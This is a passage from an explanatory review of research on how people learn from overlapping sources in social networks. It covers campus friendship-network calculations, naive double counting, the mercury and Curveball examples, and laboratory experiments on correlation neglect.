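They then computed two measures. The fraction of potential signals divides a student's signal count by the number of people who have acted so far, including her. This is the finite version of aggregative efficiency. The fraction of reachable signals leaves out her own signal and counts only earlier people whose signals could reach her through a chain of links. Only confounds can make the reachable fraction low, whereas the potential fraction can also be low because some signals had no path to her.

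In the diamond, person 3 has two signals out of three, so her potential fraction is 2/3. Her reachable fraction is 1, because the signal she lacks is person 2's, and no link carries it to her. Only person 4 loses information because of a confound, and her reachable fraction is 8/9. Averaged over the network, the potential fraction is 90 percent and the reachable fraction is 96 percent.

The average potential fraction on the campuses is 47 percent, with a range of 26 to 75 percent. Half of the campuses fall between 35 and 57 percent. On average, confounds destroy about 30 percent of reachable signals.

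The remaining loss comes from signals that haven't arrived. If friendships on a campus of average size formed at random, a rough calculation suggests that a student who acts late would be missing the signals of about 550 predecessors. Most of these predecessors are recent, because a recent signal has had few chances to pass from friend to friend. They make up about one in seven predecessors for a student in the middle of the order, but more than half for the thousandth student.

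These losses are much smaller than in the generations networks, where people in generations of a hundred use about 2 percent of all signals. This is probably in part because a student's friends are scattered through the whole order, so she can see some of the early sources directly.

Losing half the signals matters more when each signal is weak. If σ is 3, a few hundred signals are enough for near certainty, so the loss would barely change the accuracy of the last student on an average campus. If σ is 60, one signal is right only 50.7 percent of the time, and she would be right 93 percent of the time with all 7,714 signals and 84 percent of the time with 47 percent of them.

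### Clustering

Campuses differ a lot in how much they lose, and Dasaratha and He find that clustering accounts for much of the difference. To measure clustering, they take every case in which two students share a friend and calculate how often those two are friends themselves. Across the 100 campuses, this number has a correlation of 0.77 with the potential fraction and 0.85 with the reachable fraction. Caltech and Haverford College have unusually high clustering and are among the campuses that lose least.

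Their explanation is that friends of friends are often friends, so students can often see their friends' sources. The diamond shows how this could work. If its links are friendships, they form a ring of four people with no links across the middle. Adding a friendship between persons 1 and 4 turns the diamond into a shield, and adding one between persons 2 and 3 instead lets person 4 follow person 3. Either friendship creates two triangles and removes the loss entirely.

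The stronger correlation with the reachable fraction fits this explanation, because that measure isolates confounding. Dasaratha and He suggest that close-knit groups also reduce the number of people whose signals can reach a student, which would obscure the relationship between clustering and the potential fraction.

But campuses with high clustering also tend to be smaller. Jacobs, Way and colleagues (2015), in *Assembling thefacebook*, studied the same 100 campuses and found that clustering falls as the number of users grows. Some of this would happen even if students had no tendency to befriend their friends' friends. If students each had 70 friends chosen at random, two friends of the same student would be friends with each other 7 percent of the time on a campus of 1,000 but 0.3 percent of the time at Penn State. On the small campus, each student would also see a larger share of the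 people who acted before her, including more of her friends' sources. Small campuses could therefore have both more clustering and less confounding because each student knows a larger share of the campus.

The number of friends per student also varies more than threefold across campuses, and Jacobs and colleagues describe Caltech as an outlier on almost every network measure. A few unusual campuses may therefore strengthen the correlation. The correlations drop to 0.65 and 0.79 with another common measure of clustering, which averages over individual students.

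A direct test would be easy because the learning is computed. Researchers could randomly swap links within a campus while keeping every student's number of friends the same. This would break up the triangles without changing the size of the campus, so rerunning the algorithm would show how much of the difference comes from clustering. Dasaratha and He report only the correlations across campuses, which can't separate the effect of clustering from that of size.

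### Invented orders and simulated students

These calculations use real links between students, but no data on what those students learned. The results depend on an order of acting that Dasaratha and He made up, and on the assumption that students know far more than real ones do.

The share of signals used typically varied by no more than 2 percent of its average from one random order to another, but a carefully chosen order could make it much higher. If a chain of friendships ran through every student on a campus and students acted in that order, each student after the first would see the person directly ahead and no information would be lost.

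Lu and colleagues found that choosing the order in which people decide also helps when people see only choices. In a real email network of 1,133 people, with signals that were right 70 percent of the time, an average of 84 percent chose correctly when the order was random. Starting with unconnected contacts of the two best-connected people raised this to 92 percent. In *Maximizing Truth Learning in a Social Network is NP-hard*, Úradník, Wang and Gao (2025) proved that finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general method is known, and that even approximating the best result is hard.

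Random orders are a sensible default because nobody arranges real students in the best order, and Guo and colleagues treat them as the average case for the same reason. But real orders probably aren't random. Dasaratha and He's random orders put a first-year student ahead of a senior half the time, whereas on a campus older students often form their views before younger ones arrive. That would make the network more like a series of generations and could increase the loss.

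The links are also an imperfect record of who influences whom. Traud and colleagues regard Facebook friendships as a reasonable but flawed stand-in for friendships offline. Jacobs and colleagues point out that the data come from early September, when some first-year students hadn't yet arrived on campus. First-year students make up one of the four classes in the calculations, and they had fewer friends on average than older students. Their networks would have looked different a few months later.

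The least realistic assumption is that everyone knows the entire network. A student at Penn State would need to know which of 26,748 people were friends with each other and in what order they had formed their opinions. Stolarczyk and colleagues make the same assumption in their layered model but say it is unlikely to hold in realistic situations.

Li and Tan (2019), in *Locally Bayesian Learning in Networks*, study people who know only their neighbours and the links among them, and who reason as if nobody else existed. These people still learn correctly if the network consists of groups in which everyone knows everyone, joined without loops, but they can fail in other networks. This suggests that clustering may also help people with limited knowledge, though only if the groups are joined this way. The campus calculations can't test this, because they assume that every student knows the whole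 network.

### Random generations

The same algorithm also works for generations networks that are too irregular for the exact formulas. The theorem on random links describes a single early step in very large generations, so Dasaratha and He simulated generations of 100 people to see what happens later.

Each position in a generation watches 2, 4, 8 or 16 randomly chosen positions in the previous one. The researchers drew the links once, reused them for 100 generations, and repeated the whole procedure 1,000 times. In each generation, they recorded the largest gain in signal count at any of the 100 positions.

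By around generation 30, the largest gain had fallen to about two signals whatever the number of neighbours, though it fell sooner when people had more neighbours. From generation 43 onwards, no position in any simulation gained more than two signals.

The exact formula for symmetric networks predicts almost the same number. Two people who each watch *d* of 100 positions at random have *d*²/100 neighbours in common on average. Using this average in the formula gives a long-run gain of 1.98 signals for people with two neighbours and 1.99 for people with sixteen.

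Most people's learning slows well before generation 30. If every pair of people had the average overlap, someone with four neighbours would have about 55 signals in generation 4 and 122 in generation 6, but would gain only about two per generation from generation 10 on. Learning probably slows later in the best-placed positions because the neighbours there happen to overlap less.

In a second set of simulations, half of the positions had one number of neighbours and the other half had a different number. No position gained more than two signals in any generation from the 27th onwards. This is the best available evidence that the two-signal limit doesn't depend on everyone having the same number of neighbours or equal overlaps.

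The calculations on random networks don't show whether a carefully designed pattern of connections could let everyone learn faster, because randomly chosen neighbours are very unlikely to form separate groups like those in the silos model.

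## What people do when their sources overlap

Everyone in the calculations so far reasons perfectly and still loses information to hidden sources. Real people also make mistakes. An obvious one is naive learning, in which a person assumes that everyone she sees acted only on a private signal, so she never looks for common sources, visible or hidden.

Dasaratha and He (2017), in *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning*, analyse what happens when everyone is naive. Each person adds her neighbours' log-odds to her own, giving every neighbour a weight of 1. She doesn't need to know who saw whom, or even who acted first. Hardly anyone knows the whole network she learns from, so in this respect naive behaviour is more plausible than rational behaviour.

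### How naive beliefs grow

A naive newcomer in the diamond is only slightly less accurate than a rational one. She favors the correct answer as often as someone with 25/7, or about 3.57, independent signals, compared with 3.67 for a rational newcomer. But she is overconfident, and is right only 89 percent of the time when she says she is 95 percent sure.

The gap can become very wide in larger networks. Dasaratha and He prove that a naive person's weight on any earlier signal equals the number of paths by which it can reach her. When each person sees only the one before her, there is one path from each person, so naive people do exactly what rational people do. When each person sees everyone who came before, a rational person still loses no information, but the number of paths doubles with each step back, so a naive person 12 gives person 1's signal 1,024 times the weight of her own.

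The next table applies path counting to generations of ten people, where each person sees everyone in the previous generation and no one earlier. The last column gives the number of independent signals that would justify a naive person's average confidence.

| Generation | Rational signal count | Naive accuracy, in signals | Naive confidence, in signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
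| 3 | 12.98 | 12.19 | 111 |
| 4 | 14.95 | 12.22 | 1,111 |
| 10 | 26.61 | 12.22 | 1.1 billion |

The number of paths to the first generation grows tenfold with every new generation, so those ten people's signals soon outweigh nearly everything else. Naive people's accuracy stops improving at about the level that 12.2 signals would give. If σ is 3, they are wrong 12 percent of the time in every later generation, and by generation 4 they are practically certain of their answers, right or wrong. Rational people in generation 10 are wrong 4 percent of the time, and their error rate is still slowly falling.

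### Certain and wrong

Eyster and Rabin prove that a society can become certain of the wrong state even if people aren't completely naive. They consider people who react too strongly to what recent predecessors agree on. If the last few people all raise their log-odds by some amount, the next person raises hers by at least 1 + *c* times that amount, where *c* is a fixed number above zero. Such a society has a positive probability of this error if nobody anti-imitates anyone and private signals can be arbitrarily strong. It's enough for people to treat ten predecessors as two independent sources, and the result holds even if they greatly overweight their own signals.

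Rational people who face a hidden source also react slightly more than one for one, but the excess shrinks towards zero as information accumulates, so no fixed *c* describes it. A hidden source therefore only slows rational people's learning, whereas naive people may never recover from a bad start.

Dasaratha and He calculate how likely a naive society is to end up wrong. Suppose everyone sees all her predecessors but gives each a weight of *q* instead of 1, which is a smoothed version of a network where each link exists with probability *q*. The society then ends up as accurate as one person with (*q* + 2)/*q* independent signals. That is 9 signals when *q* is 1/4, 3.67 when *q* is 3/4, and 3 when *q* is 1. If σ is 2, the society settles on the wrong answer 7 percent of the time when *q* is 1/4 and 17 percent when *q* is 3/4.

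Extra links do harm here because they let the first few people influence everyone else before much other evidence has arrived. Separation between groups helps for the same reason. In a population of two groups, strengthening the links between them raises the risk of a wrong consensus more than strengthening the links within them. But Dasaratha and He find that when people can choose between only two actions, two groups that mostly watch their own members may settle permanently on opposite choices, even though each sees more and more people from the other group.

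### Mercury and Curveball

In Eyster and Rabin's model, doctors see what their predecessors prescribed but not whether it worked. A naive doctor who sees 700 others using a medicine is almost certain that it works, even if hundreds of her own patients have died on it. When doctors each treat very few patients, they nearly always settle permanently on the first medicine that seems to cure someone. If good medicines cure one patient in five, bad ones cure one in ten, and only one medicine in ten is good, that first medicine is bad 82 percent of the time.

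The historical example is mercury, the leading treatment for syphilis from the 16th century to the early 20th. It was expensive and had horrible, sometimes fatal side effects. Doctors in military hospitals, who kept the best records of the time, noticed that patients with little or no treatment did better than those who took mercury. In the infamous Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, researchers withheld treatment from infected Black men. The death rate among these men was about 10 percent lower than among comparable patients elsewhere who received the standard treatment, mostly mercury.

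Eyster and Rabin are careful about this evidence, which they call merely suggestive. Nobody ran a proper trial, the disease progresses unpredictably over decades, and it is still hard to prove that mercury did more harm than good. The case also can't show why doctors believed in it. They may have copied each other without noticing how little independent evidence there was, but they may also have misread what they saw in their own patients. (Mercury may have soothed sores.)

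Intelligence officers call a related problem circular reporting: one source's claim comes back by several routes and looks like confirmation. After the invasion of Iraq, President George W. Bush set up a commission to find out why American agencies had been wrong about its weapons. The commission reported in 2005 that the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories had rested almost entirely on one Iraqi informant, codenamed Curveball, who had made up his story. His account had reached American analysts as almost a hundred separate reports. The commission also criticised the daily briefings for senior officials for repeating the same material so often that a few sources looked like many.

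Like the newcomer, the officials who read those briefings couldn't see how much the reports had in common. But the theory assumes honest sources, and Curveball was lying. A perfect correction for overlap would have made the officials less confident, but it wouldn't have shown them that the story was false.

### Experiments where the source is in plain view

Economists can't separate naive reasoning from other mistakes in historical cases, so they have turned to laboratory experiments. In most of these, participants can see the common source. They can therefore correct for the overlap exactly, and any remaining error comes from their own reasoning.

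*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) has the cleanest design. Participants, mostly students in Bonn, estimated a number, such as how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent and equally reliable estimate. In one task the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75.

One group of participants saw these four numbers. The other group saw computer A's estimate (12) and three reports, which were the averages of A's estimate with B's (10.5), C's (11) and D's (6). They could recover B's estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and the others in the same way. Someone who simply averaged the four numbers on the screen would guess 9.88, because A's estimate is included in all four.

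The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. In nine of ten such tasks, the two groups' guesses differed significantly, in the direction that double counting would produce. Enke and Zimmermann measure each person's naivety on a scale from 0 for someone who corrects fully to 1 for someone who averages the numbers on the screen. The median was 0.05 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. Most people corrected either almost fully or hardly at all.

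Participants did worse when there was more to look at, even if the arithmetic was no harder. With only two computers and one intermediary the error vanished, though in that version the intermediary's report was already the right answer. Enke and Zimmermann then added two redundant reports to this simple version without adding any necessary steps, and naivety rose by about a third of the scale. Tripling the payments made people spend longer on the tasks but didn't make them any less naive. Having people switch between overlapping and independent reports, with a warning to check which kind they had, roughly halved average naivety, from 0.54 to 0.29.

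So most participants could do the arithmetic but didn't realize they needed to. This is encouraging, since pointing out an overlap is easier than teaching arithmetic. But participants learned little from experience alone. Enke and Zimmermann had people trade assets using overlapping reports and announced the true values and everyone's profits after each round, yet prices remained distorted.

### When people learn from people

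The intermediaries in that experiment were computers that followed a known rule. In *An Experiment on Social Mislearning* (Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2018), 168 London students learned from one another. Each participant received a signal, the number of heads minus tails in 100 coin flips. She had to state the sum of her own signal and the signals of everyone who had moved before her, and she lost money in proportion to her error. Everyone could see all earlier entries.

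In half of the sessions, people acted one at a time, so each person's right answer was the previous entry plus their own signal. About 75 percent of decisions followed this rule. Participants earned £18.25 on average, compared with £16.99 if they had ignored everyone else.

In the other sessions four people moved at a time, which calls for the same kind of anti-imitation as the earlier example with three people at each stage. In the third round, participants had to add the second-round entries to their own signal and subtract three times the first-round total. They did so in only about 35 percent of third-round decisions, and they made the more complicated corrections needed in the last three rounds only about 10 percent of the time. By the sixth round, the first round's signals had about 20 times their proper weight. The correct answers in that round were mostly between 10 and 70 in absolute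 value, but the average entry was over 600.

Participants in these sessions earned £14.93 on average. They would have earned £18.32 if they had stated their own signals and looked at nobody else. Being able to learn from others made them worse off, even though they had everything they needed to avoid losing any information.

One participant applied the rational formula perfectly in the sixth round and entered −2,046, when the right answer was −2, because the formula assumes that everyone earlier had used it too, and they hadn't. Anti-imitation with large weights can therefore produce large errors among real people, even when nobody misreads anyone else's belief. Eyster and colleagues calculate that participants in these sessions would have done best by shrinking what they inferred from others by 98 percent, which amounts to ignoring them.

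The design limits what we can conclude about everyday learning, because adding up coin flips requires no probability theory. The authors aren't sure in which direction this matters. People may find overlap easier to notice among opinions than among numbers, or the experiment may make the logic clearer than any real situation would.

### When many sources are out of sight

*An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning* (Dasaratha and He, 2019) was designed to study naivety, but hidden common sources were frequent in it. The 1,040 participants, recruited online, were arranged in 260 groups of 40, and each person took part in ten groups. Participants guessed in turn which of two states was true. Each had a private signal that was right 69 percent of the time and saw each earlier guess with a fixed probability, 1/4 in the 130 sparse groups and 3/4 in the 130 dense ones. Participants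 knew the probability but not who had seen whom.

The table compares the last eight people in each group with two theoretical benchmarks for the same positions. Someone using only her private signal would be right 69 percent of the time.

| | Sparse groups | Dense groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 77.9% | 73.3% |
| Naive people | 88% | 78% |
| Rational people | not calculated | at least 97% |

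Social learning improved accuracy twice as much in the sparse groups as in the dense groups, a difference that chance would produce about 2 percent of the time. Of the two theories, only the naive one predicts this direction. Early participants did slightly better in the dense groups, which the naive theory also predicts, because early on there is little overlap to neglect and extra observations help.

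Dasaratha and He show that hidden sources can't be the main explanation for this pattern, although they could in principle have produced it. Rational people would have had more confounds to deal with in the dense groups. For any two of a person's neighbours and any earlier participant, the chance that both neighbours saw that participant but the person herself didn't is 14 percent in the dense groups and 5 percent in the sparse ones. But if everyone before her was rational, a rational person late in a dense group could be right 97 percent of the time by using her own signal and the latest guess she can see. Participants fell more than 20 percentage points short of that, so most of their loss came from how they reasoned.

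A follow-up three years later supports this reading. The first 32 people in each group saw no one else's guesses, so their own guesses were independent and there was no common source to neglect. This time, later participants who saw more people's guesses were right more often, 72.5 percent of the time against 68.2 percent for those who saw fewer.

Neither experiment tests exactly how individuals reasoned. Dasaratha and He point out that partial naivety, or a mixture of naive and sophisticated people, could produce the same results. Because participants chose between only two options, they also passed on less information than they would have by announcing their exact beliefs.

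### Other errors pull the other way

Some psychologists have found that people do allow for overlap between their sources. Whalen, Griffiths and Buchsbaum (2018), in *Sensitivity to Shared Information in Social Learning*, ran three experiments in which informants had drawn coloured balls from one of two urns, and participants judged which urn it was. Cognition and Culture's summary, *Sensitivity to shared information in social learning*, reports that participants took account of where the informants' knowledge came from. *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, a later paper from the same group, describes the adults' judgments as consistent with a Bayesian model. Not all psychologists have found this sensitivity.

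The disagreement with the economists may be smaller than it looks. Enke and Zimmermann also found that people handle overlap well when they have little else to attend to, which is the case when a few informants obviously share a source. Overlap becomes hard to handle when there are dozens of predecessors, as in the density experiment, or several rounds of corrections to track.

People also make the opposite error of giving too little weight to what others know. Conlon and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, find that people systematically give information from others less weight than their own, even when they have obtained it. In the density experiment, too, participants went against their own signals only about a third as often as naive people would have.

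Hossain and Okui (2019), in *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, found both errors in the same participants, who neglected correlation almost completely and also undervalued information about what others had done. In the diamond, the two errors nearly cancel out in their effect on confidence. Someone who overlooks the overlap but discounts her friends' opinions by half gives each a weight of 0.5, somewhat below the rational 2/3, and ends up a little too cautious.

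People who habitually discount others by half do not adjust for the number of neighbours, as they should. With ten neighbours and one hidden source, the rational weight on each neighbour is 0.18. In generations of ten, a person who gives each neighbour a weight of 0.5 puts a total weight of 5 on the previous generation. This is far above 1, so Eyster and Rabin's theorem still applies, and a society of such people can still become certain of the wrong answer, though it will take a little longer.

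### Do people say where they heard it?

Laboratory participants usually see only a number or a choice from others. In conversation, people can also explain their views, and a friend who says "I read that in the paper" reveals the common source. Field evidence on whether people do this is thin and mixed.

Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, compared Bayesian learning with the DeGroot rule, under which people average their neighbours' latest opinions and often count the same information twice. Each participant received one private signal about which of two states was true, then guessed repeatedly after seeing their neighbours' previous guesses. They could not see anyone beyond their immediate neighbours, so some sources were hidden here too. The model fitted the data best when everyone used a version of the DeGroot rule, and adding Bayesian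 learners did not improve the fit. But participants could share only their guesses, so they could not explain where their opinions came from and help each other avoid double counting, as people can in conversation.

In *Treasure Hunt*, Möbius, Phan and Szeidl (2015) studied learning through actual conversations. They compared a naive model, in which people double-count signals that reach them by several routes, with one in which people "tag" information by saying who it came from. The tagged model fitted better once they allowed for information often failing to get through.

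If people tag what they pass on, the newcomer's problem disappears. Her friends would tell her the critic's view and their own experiences separately, and she could count each once. A mentor in a firm can do something similar by revealing only one signal.

The same study also found that information travelled at most two steps from its source, and that second-hand reports were noisy. This short reach avoids most double counting, but only because most information never arrives. In the earlier example with generations of ten, if people pass on individual signals with perfect tags but only for two steps, everyone from generation 3 onwards has 21 signals, her own and those of the previous two generations. Rational people who announce only their beliefs have 13 signals in generation 3 and don't pass 21 until generation 8. Tagging is therefore better for several generations, but it never gives anyone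 more than 21 signals.

### The missing experiment

None of these experiments showed a common source to some participants and hid it from others while keeping everything else the same. That comparison would directly measure the loss from an informational confound. The density experiment had hidden sources, but changing the number of links also changed the amount of overlap, the amount of information and the number of hidden sources.

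If participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment didn't see computer A's estimate directly, the experiment couldn't test for naivety, because the best estimate would be the average of the three remaining reports. Rational and naive people would both give that average, which would be as accurate as the average of three independent estimates, rather than the four available in the original design. They would differ only in how sure they were, which the experiment didn't measure.

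A question with two possible answers and a larger crowd would work better. Suppose a participant has her own signal and sees the exact beliefs of ten people, all of whom have seen the same other person, the source. The next table shows her accuracy, measured in signals, and how often she would favor the correct answer if σ is 3.

| | Source hidden | Source visible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rational participant | 4.64 (76%) | 12 (88%) |
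| Naive participant | 3.97 (75%) | 3.67 (74%) |

A rational participant loses the equivalent of more than seven signals when the source is hidden. A naive participant does slightly better when it is hidden, because she has one copy fewer of the source's signal to count. Perfect reasoning therefore makes people much more accurate when they can see the source, but only a little more accurate when they can't. If real participants are mostly naive, as in the four-at-a-time sessions, showing them the source without comment might not help them. An experiment with a third group, who see the source and are reminded that the ten others have seen it, could show how much of the loss people can recover.
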